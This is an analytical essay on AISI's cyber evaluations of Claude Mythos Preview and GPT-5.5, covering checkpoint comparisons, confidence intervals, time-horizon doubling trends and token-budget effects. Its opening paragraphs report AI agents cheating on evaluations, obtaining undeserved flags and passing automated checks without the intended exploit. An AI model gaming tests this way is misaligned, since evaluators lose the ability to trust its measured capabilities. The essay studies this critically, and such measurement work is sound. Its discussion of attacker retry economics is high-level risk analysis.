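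In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's US counterpart, and counted only the runs "solved" by cheating. These made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and at least 4.8% on an internal test of exploiting known flaws. The second rate was higher because models could pass the automatic check without using the intended flaw. The center's tests and models differ from AISI's, so the rates don't transfer directly, but Cybench is the closer match because it also requires a flag. Even the higher rate would account for only about five of AISI's 105 expert attempts.

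Subtracting the 7.8% from the 73% would be wrong, because the 7.8% counts attempts to cheat rather than successes, it includes tasks of all difficulties while the 73% is for expert tasks only, and AISI had already reviewed the April results by hand. Cheating adds a few points of uncertainty to the score, probably less than the small number of expert tasks does. It is also unlikely to explain why Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat nearly twice as often.

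The July figures probably don't include any attempts on The Last Ones, if the match with the 95 narrow tasks is more than a coincidence. Checking for undeserved successes is easier on that range, because only three attempts completed it and AISI could examine each one closely. At expert level, reviewers looking for undeserved flags had about 77 successful attempts to go through.

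## Was the newer checkpoint really better?

On 13 May 2026, a month after its first results, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint was probably better than the first, but the doubling on The Last Ones is weak evidence of that, because with only ten attempts per version the difference could easily be due to chance.

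AISI shows the newer checkpoint's average number of steps only as a line on a chart. Six of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, for a total of 192, so the average across all ten was between 19.2 and 31.6. If the four failed attempts got as far as the first checkpoint's failures did, about 18 steps each, the average was about 26, compared with the first checkpoint's 22 in April. McFadyen and colleagues, who used the newer checkpoint's results, call its average "high (but not maximal)".

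The nearest published figure is for other models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, says the most cyber-capable US models, which it doesn't name, averaged 28.5 steps. The best publicly released models completed the range in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, so an average in the high twenties seems to correspond to that completion rate.

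### Two versions under one name

Two checkpoints of a model usually have the same design, but training keeps adjusting the weights, so the later one may succeed at tasks the earlier one failed. Late in training, models often practise tasks such as coding and are rewarded when they succeed. More of this practice could plausibly improve the planning and persistence that a cyber range requires. Neither AISI nor Epoch AI explains how the training of Mythos Preview's two checkpoints differed.

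Epoch AI says the first checkpoint was internal and the newer one was the version Project Glasswing partners received on 7 April. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also reports that partners got the newer checkpoint. AISI doesn't say which version partners had, but it says it got access to the newer checkpoint after its April post. If Epoch AI is right about the date, partners had been using the stronger version for six days when AISI published its results for the weaker one.

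AISI's April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower was correct for the version AISI tested, but probably already out of date for the version in use. For the next month, AISI's published results understated the capabilities of the version partners had.

The shared name also confused the public argument. Some sceptics pointed out that Mythos Preview did no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI found some merit in this, because some of those scores came from the first checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. After AISI's second post, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gave the May range results without mentioning a newer checkpoint, and Anthropic also left it out when it cited the completion of both ranges on 22 May. A reader who remembered 3 out of 10 from April could easily have thought that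 AISI had rerun the same model and got a better result.

AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". This makes it harder to rely on tests made before release. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to act on the results, for example by delaying the release or adding safeguards, but the developer may then release a more capable version than the one tested. Testing the final version avoids that problem but leaves little time to respond.

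As a compromise, evaluators could test an early checkpoint thoroughly, then repeat a few of the hardest tasks on the final version. Ten attempts at Cooling Tower with the version that partners received would probably have been enough to reveal a change.

A finding that a model can do a task also tends to stay true longer than a finding that it can't. A later checkpoint can usually still do what an earlier one did, although further training sometimes makes a model worse at a task or more likely to refuse it. A finding of failure may stop being true after a few more weeks of training. This is why AISI's April conclusion about small, weakly defended networks held up, while its finding of failure on Cooling Tower didn't.

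### Could the doubling be luck?

If AISI ran each checkpoint on The Last Ones thousands of times, the share of completed attempts would settle near a long-run rate. A comparison of the two checkpoints should be based on these rates, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of each, much as ten tosses give only a rough idea of whether a coin is fair.

A Wilson interval shows how rough the estimate is by giving every long-run rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For a candidate rate *p*, the results of ten attempts have a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), which is how much they typically vary around *p*. The interval includes *p* if the observed result is within 1.96 standard deviations of it, a distance that covers about 95% of results when there are enough attempts.

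For the first checkpoint, the observed result is 30%. If its long-run rate were 50%, the standard deviation would be about 16 percentage points. The result is 20 points below 50%, or about 1.3 standard deviations, so 50% stays in. If the long-run rate were 70%, the result would be nearly three standard deviations too low, so 70% is out. Checking every rate in this way gives these 95% intervals:

- **First checkpoint, 3 of 10:** about 11% to 60%.
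- **Newer checkpoint, 6 of 10:** about 31% to 83%.

The Clopper–Pearson method, which is more cautious, gives about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint. The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap a great deal under either method, so both could have had the same long-run rate, such as 45%.

Two rates can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap a little, so the overlap doesn't settle the question. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were equally good.

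Imagine writing the outcome of each of the 20 attempts on a card. Nine cards say "completed" and eleven say "failed". Shuffle them and deal ten to each checkpoint. There are 184,756 possible hands for the newer checkpoint, and 27,720 of them contain exactly six completions:

C(9,6) × C(11,4) / C(20,10) = 84 × 330 / 184,756 ≈ 15%

Here C(9,6) is the number of ways to choose six of the nine completions, and C(11,4) the number of ways to choose four of the eleven failures. Adding the cases with seven, eight or nine completions brings the chance to about 18%. An equal gap in favour of the first checkpoint would have been just as surprising, so the usual version of the test counts gaps in both directions and gives *p* ≈ 0.37.

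If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. That isn't the chance that they were equally good, which the test can't give because it assumes they were.

The test also had little chance of detecting a real improvement. With ten attempts each and three completions by the first checkpoint, the newer one would have needed nine completions for the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the long-run completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates, built from the Wilson interval for each, runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better, so the results are consistent with no improvement and with one much larger than a doubling.

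### Evidence beyond The Last Ones

The newer checkpoint's completions of Cooling Tower are more persuasive, because the first checkpoint got stuck there. AISI's April post doesn't give the number of attempts, but Epoch AI lists all other models at 0 out of 10. If that includes the first checkpoint, a split of three completions to none, in either direction, would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so this evidence is also weak on its own. A model with a 15% chance of completing the range on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about one time in five.

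The evidence is stronger when the two ranges are combined. The newer checkpoint had nine of the twelve completions. The card exercise can be repeated for both ranges, dealing with the nine completions of The Last Ones and the three of Cooling Tower separately. If the checkpoints were equally good, one or the other would get at least nine completions about 7% of the time. This figure assumes that the first checkpoint had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, and the evidence would be weaker if it had fewer. AISI can't have picked a lucky version out of many, because McFadyen and colleagues report that it tested only two.

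The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower three times, which is better evidence than one completion because a single success can be a fluke. McFadyen and colleagues apply a two-success standard to capture-the-flag tasks, and by that standard the range is within the newer checkpoint's reach.

The two checkpoints also seem to have used their tokens differently on The Last Ones. The first checkpoint's average was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, whereas the newer one's had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues define levelling off as growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens is only about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the average could rise by no more than 0.3 percentage points in that half. One extra step in one of ten attempts would have exceeded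 that.

Taken literally, this means the newer checkpoint completed no further steps after 50 million tokens, halfway through its budget. It got further than the first checkpoint, apparently using fewer tokens.

Other tests also suggest that the newer checkpoint was better. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index to compare models tested on different benchmarks. On this index, the newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI considers very close to the first checkpoint, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This suggests that the newer checkpoint was very roughly four months of progress ahead of the first, although the intervals overlap.

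The index isn't fully independent of AISI's tests. Epoch AI names AISI's ranges among the four benchmarks behind much of the newer checkpoint's lead, so the results on The Last Ones count again in the index. The comparison is also partly indirect, because the two checkpoints didn't take all the same tests. The index uses a score from the first checkpoint for CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark on detecting attacks, and one from the newer checkpoint for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Cooling Tower, however, contributes nothing to the newer checkpoint's lead, because AISI didn't publish the average number of steps that Epoch AI needed.

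The newer checkpoint was probably better. It did better on both the ranges and the wider benchmarks, and developers continue training a model in order to improve it. The best single guess from the completions is that it was twice as likely to complete The Last Ones, but the true ratio could easily be much higher or lower.

### Why an unreliable model can still be dangerous

The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate may not matter very much to an attacker who can try again. At 30%, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%.

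| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success at 30% each | At 60% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts is uncertain because it is calculated from the first checkpoint's estimated success rate of 30%. Using the ends of that rate's Wilson interval instead gives a chance of anywhere from about 44% to 99%.

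Cost would not be much of an obstacle. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. AISI put an Opus attempt at roughly $85, so five full attempts with Mythos Preview would cost about $2,100 at that rate. An attacker could also save money by stopping attempts early. If the newer checkpoint gains nothing after 50 million tokens, two attempts stopped at that point cost no more than one full attempt and raise the chance of at least one success from 60% to 84%.

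The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is reasonable for The Last Ones, because each attempt can start on a fresh copy of the network. But on a real network, the effects of one attempt can carry over to the next. A stolen password could make the next attempt easier, while a crashed server could block it. The attacker also has to keep the initial foothold, which an ordinary software update might remove.

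The 30% figure also applies to only one network, which the model is known to be able to beat. Another company's network may contain an obstacle that the model can never get past, in which case all five attempts would fail. The attacker could then move on to a different target, unless they wanted that particular company's data.

The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody notices the failed attempts. It holds in The Last Ones only because there are no defenders. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 50% chance that the company notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success within five attempts at 30% each falls from 83% to about 46%. If the company always notices, the attacker gets only one attempt, and the chance is 30%. Even these estimates are generous to the attacker, because they assume that staff never interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have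 succeeded.

Retrying matters less as models become more reliable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved a harder network than The Last Ones in every completed run. An attacker with a model that reliable would rarely need a second attempt, so a company could not count on noticing a failed attempt before a successful one.

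## How fast is AI cyber capability growing?

The length of the cyber tasks that the best AI models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't tell by how much, because even its longest tasks were too easy for them.

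### How to calculate a time horizon

AISI tracks progress with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated reliability, which in AISI's main results is 80%. AISI calculates it from the narrow cyber suite, because in May 2026 it had only two cyber ranges, too few for the purpose. The calculation has five steps:

1. AISI gives each task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.
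2. The model attempts every task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI records how often it succeeds.
3. AISI fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at any human completion time. The curve normally slopes down, because models fail more often at tasks that take people longer.
4. The point where the curve drops to 80% is the model's time horizon.
5. AISI repeats this for the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential trend to their horizons. The doubling time comes from that trend.

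METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks. It uses a logistic curve, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write such a curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human completion time, *h* is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 80% gives *t* = *h* × 0.25^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *k* is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours could therefore have an 80% horizon of one hour or of 15 minutes, so it is a mistake to compare horizons quoted at different reliabilities.

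For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would be expected to succeed 80% of the time at tasks like those in the narrow suite that take human experts 16 minutes.

The 16 minutes refers to how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish sooner. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on software tasks they complete successfully. The 80% is an average, so the model's chance of success at a particular 16-minute task may be higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of the software tasks close to its 50% horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

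### From 8 months to 4.7

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. AISI's two estimates give very different results:

- **Doubling every 8 months:** 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year.
- **Doubling every 4.7 months:** 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year.

Starting from 16 minutes, the best models would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, the figures would be roughly 2 hours and 9 hours.

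AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by over 40% between November and February, but progress may not have sped up that much, because the estimate depends on which models are included in the trend. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AISI doesn't give the starting date for the November estimate in its May post, so part of the drop may come from using a different period.

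Estimates of growth can depend heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but every 89 days since 2024. Both figures use the same tasks and method, but the second leaves out a year of older models, which makes the doubling time about a third shorter.

AISI also checked whether one unusual model was responsible for its February result by refitting the trend with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. This range isn't a full margin of error, because leaving out a model can't reveal a mistake that affects all of them, such as a wrong figure for how long one of the tasks takes a human.

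The human time estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. If AISI estimates that a task takes ten hours but an expert would need only five, the results overstate the ability of every model that solves it. Models might also have done better or worse on a different set of long tasks.

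Some errors in human times would barely affect the doubling time. If experts could do every task in half the time AISI assumes, every model's horizon would be half as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's software data by allowing for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

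An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by timing stronger people on the harder tasks. AISI's estimate would have a similar problem if its experts misjudged long tasks more than short ones. AISI's doubling time is probably more reliable than any horizon it gives for a single model, but neither is very precise.

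### Why Mythos Preview went off the scale

Mythos Preview came out about six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend, the best models would by then have a time horizon of around 40 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months, or around 28 minutes with a doubling time of 8 months. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

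Finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% requires some tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview's results show no drop at that length. Its success rate could therefore fall on slightly longer tasks or stay high on much longer ones.

AISI showed this uncertainty by randomly resampling its tasks and attempts 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper end of the resulting range was very high, probably because the model failed so rarely in some samples that the fitted curve hardly sloped down. A model that succeeded at 90% of tasks of every length would have no 80% time horizon, because its curve would never fall to 80%.

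The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, even with 50 million tokens. AISI grades difficulty by the experience a person needs, so a task that requires ten years of experience may take only two hours. Since the model solved all the longest tasks, most of its failures were probably on shorter ones. A method that assumes longer tasks are harder doesn't fit that pattern well.

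The narrow suite is therefore close to saturated, meaning the best models score too high on it to be distinguished. According to AISI, success rates without the token cap are so high that time horizons cannot be calculated. The cap began as a way to compare new models fairly with old ones, and it now also keeps the tasks hard enough to be useful.

METR ran into the same problem. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would fix this, but calibrating a 40-hour task by timing three experts takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts may not finish. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

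In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster trend. AISI could show that they had substantially exceeded the old trend, but it could not measure well by how much with its tasks.

### What a larger token budget changes

AISI's token cap makes the best models look less capable than they are. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published an experiment on how a larger budget affects performance. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. All the models did better with more budget, but the newer ones gained more. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget typical in the field.

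The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a 10-million-token limit, those tasks would have appeared to be beyond the models' abilities.

AISI found that success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. Each gain takes more tokens than the last, so the next 5 points or so would require another 50 million.

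*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's cyber ranges. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance here too, by up to 59%, and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

A fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so a failure there may only mean that the attempt ended too soon. In July, AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each task, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose with human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

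Individual tasks can be far from this average. For example, Mythos Preview solved 8- to 12-hour tasks within 2.5 million tokens, a budget that AISI's figures suggest much shorter tasks would normally use up. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally solve cyber tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, so the number needed for a task of a given length is probably falling.

For the most capable models in July, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The horizons therefore grew six- or sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens. If the budget alone had limited the models, AISI's rule implies that the horizons would have grown at least 20-fold, so the models' skill must also have limited them.

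Lyptus Research found a similar effect at smaller token budgets. It measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

A larger token budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from it. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 10 minutes with a small budget and 20 minutes with a large one, while a model released a year later has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. Over that year, the horizon grew 12-fold with the small budget (about 3.6 doublings) and 42-fold with the large one (about 5.4 doublings), so the trend is 50% steeper with the large budget. In AISI's actual data, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

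The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. The small cap lets AISI compare new models with old ones that could not have made good use of 50 million tokens. To judge risk, it is better to consider how much an attacker would be willing to spend, and even the larger budget costs only around $10 an attempt. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, this cost first falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. An attacker who wanted the most successes for their money would set the budget near the point where this cost is lowest.

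If tokens get cheaper, an attacker with the same amount of money can buy more of them each year, so the length of the tasks they can complete grows faster than it would with a fixed number of tokens.

### Why the July figures don't match 4.7 months

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI's July study found doubling times of 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. In May, AISI had published a much longer doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, for the same suite and the same 2.5-million-token cap.

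The trends differ mainly because they cover different periods. AISI estimated the 4.7 months in February 2026, from models released since late 2024. The July trend covers only models released in the past year, and the ones AISI plotted include GPT-5.5, which came out after February and was well above the old trend. When progress speeds up, a trend over the last year mostly reflects the faster progress, while a longer trend averages it with the slower progress that came before.

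AISI also changed its method. In July it used a "penalised" fit, a common technique that discourages extreme curves, so that the calculation gives a finite horizon even when a model rarely fails. It also calculated horizons for different token budgets by checking how many tokens a model had used when it succeeded. For example, a success after 10 million tokens would count as a success under the 50-million budget but as a failure under the 2.5-million budget. These changes may account for some of the difference, but AISI hasn't published a comparison that separates them from the effect of the newer models.

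Claude Sonnet 4.5's result allows a rough check on the shorter doubling time. Its horizon was 16 minutes in September 2025, and the July study found a horizon of roughly 2 hours for the best models under the same cap. That is a 7.5-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings. If the best models came out seven or eight months after Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled every 73 to 84 days, which is within the reported range. The check mixes AISI's two methods, so it shows only that a doubling time of two to three months is plausible for that period.

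The more recent period, the new method and the larger token budget therefore account for the gap between 143 days and 40 to 50 days. Using the midpoint of each range, the first two shorten the doubling time from 143 days to about 79, and the larger budget shortens it to about 45. The "60% steeper" trend describes only the effect of the larger budget. Applying the 60% to the 143 days (4.7 months) would give about 89 days, roughly twice the figure AISI found at 50 million tokens.

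The figures at the larger budget are less certain than those at the smaller one. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite in May, when the longest took 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. AISI said in May that it could not calculate horizons without the cap because models succeeded too often. The penalised fit makes an estimate possible, but the result depends partly on how strongly the method discourages extreme curves. The finding that more tokens make recent progress look faster is well supported, but the specific doubling time of 40 to 50 days is not.

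### Estimates from outside AISI

Other researchers have also found doubling times of a few months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a June 2025 estimate of about 5 months for offensive cyber tasks. That estimate used five sets of tasks and one attempt per task, and the best models had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes. Lyptus Research later found a doubling time of 5.7 months measured from 2024, compared with 9.8 months measured from 2019.

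METR's tasks mostly cover software engineering and machine learning, with some cybersecurity. From METR's data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time to 4 months. In November 2026, METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

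| Estimate | Reliability | Doubling time | Growth if it lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| The Decoder on AISI's July study, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 67–91 days | 16–44 times |
| The Decoder on AISI's July study, 50 million tokens | 80% | 40–50 days | 160–560 times |
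| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, cyber since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, from METR's software data since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, mainly software, November 2026 | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last column shows how much growth depends on the doubling time, and it isn't a forecast. Growth of several hundred times in a year would take the best models from 14-hour tasks to tasks that need several years of expert work. No one has shown that models can keep up the July pace for a year, and AISI describes its own exponential trend as an imperfect model, not a prediction.

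The METR doubling times of 4.2 and 3.6 months don't establish that growth accelerated between May and November, because they aren't directly comparable. AISI calculated the first for the 80% horizon, while METR calculated the second for the 50% horizon with a changed set of tasks. In January, METR's own figure for the 50% horizon since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. All three doubling times are roughly three to four months, but they don't show whether the pace is rising.

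The agreement between AISI's cyber trend and METR's software trend is still useful, because the two groups used different tasks and made their own estimates of how long those tasks take people. A flaw in AISI's long cyber tasks couldn't have produced METR's trend. But both groups test many of the same models with similar methods, so they could share some errors.

One possible shared error is assuming that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

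If AISI's cyber tasks follow the same pattern, some of the rapid growth in 2025 came from models passing through an easy stretch of task lengths. Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes, was in the middle of that stretch. But this can't explain the jump in spring 2026, because the best models had probably moved beyond 30 minutes by then, where longer tasks get harder again. If anything, Fithian's result makes the progress of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look more impressive.

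Progress on tests may also be faster than progress in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

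Naam's comparison is about research work, and its projections come from general capability scores, so it doesn't show that AISI's cyber horizons are 33 times too long. Test results may carry over to practice better for hacking than for research, because a stolen password either works or doesn't, while the quality of a research project is often hard to judge. But a real company's network is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, so doubling the time horizon on AISI's suite wouldn't necessarily double the length of attack a model can carry out against a real target.

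Progress is uneven even on the tests. In July, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. The exponential trend averages many gains and some losses, so it is a poor guide to whether the next model will be better at a particular kind of attack.

### Has the faster pace lasted?

AI progress in general has probably been faster since late 2025, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the jump in cyber capability began a lasting, faster trend. AISI could have tested this by measuring the models that came after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same way, but by late November 2026 it had published no newer doubling time for cyber than July's.

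The July estimate can't show whether progress has accelerated or just made a single large step, because it already includes part of the jump. A single step makes the trend over the following year look steeper even if progress then returns to its old pace, and a real acceleration does the same. Telling them apart requires enough later models to see whether the horizon keeps rising at the new rate.

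METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time suggests that progress at least didn't stall. A doubling time that short would be surprising so late in the year if the spring models had been a one-off gain followed by a long pause. But the estimate is mostly about software. It is also only slightly shorter than the 4.2 months that AISI had calculated from METR's earlier data, so it fits a steady, fast trend about as well as an accelerating one.

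The best evidence of a lasting acceleration comes from Anthropic and concerns general ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that progress on an index combining many benchmarks was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up, which would make it more likely to continue than if it had come from a single lucky training run.

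That finding also has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The assessment covers one company, and a general index can rise quickly without cyber skills rising at the same rate. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so faster general progress would probably make models better at hacking too.

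Later models have also completed harder ranges than the two Mythos Preview completed, so cyber capability has continued to rise since May. A completed range shows that a model has passed a certain level, but AISI can't calculate a doubling time from it. To do that, AISI would need new tasks that are long enough for the best models to fail some of them, and the time each one takes a human.

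## Was Mythos Preview exceptional among AI models?

Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing exploits and at long network attacks, but rivals soon caught up. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first checkpoint on AISI's tests. The newer checkpoint was probably much better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had a stronger model by October 2026. By November, anyone could download a model that was probably about as good at attacking networks.

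Mythos Preview may have broken from the past trend while being only slightly ahead of its rivals. It completed The Last Ones, which no earlier model had done, and Epoch AI estimated that the newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 is evidence that rival models were advancing at a similar pace. In July, AISI counted both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

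### The comparison with GPT-5.5

AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. AISI gave these scores margins of error of 8.0 and 8.7 percentage points, respectively.

The gap of 2.8 points is much smaller than its uncertainty. Combining the two margins of error gives √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 12 points, so the scores are compatible with a clear lead for either model. If the suite had 21 expert tasks with five attempts each, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times out of 105 and Mythos Preview 72 times. The averages can't show which model is better, but a task-by-task comparison might, since both models attempted the same tasks.

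The evidence that both models were ahead of the rest is better. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, which would be 17 and 21 fewer successes than Mythos Preview. OpenAI's score rose 19 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so Anthropic was not the only company whose models had suddenly improved.

The 68.6% is also puzzling, because AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April. AISI's April and May posts and the press reports don't explain the change. If both scores are based on 105 attempts, the number of successes fell from 77 to 72, and that difference of five matches the number of attempts at each task. AISI may have corrected or replaced a task, since the suite changes over time. It may also have repeated the attempts, or decided on review that some flags didn't count. The newer checkpoint is an unlikely explanation, because AISI said that checkpoint had stronger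 cyber results than the first.

GPT-5.5 is ahead of Mythos Preview if Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and behind if it scored 73%, so the expert scores don't support ranking one above the other. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* nevertheless reported that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks.

The models were just as close on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, and both averaged around 22 steps. In May, AISI gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, without explaining the change.

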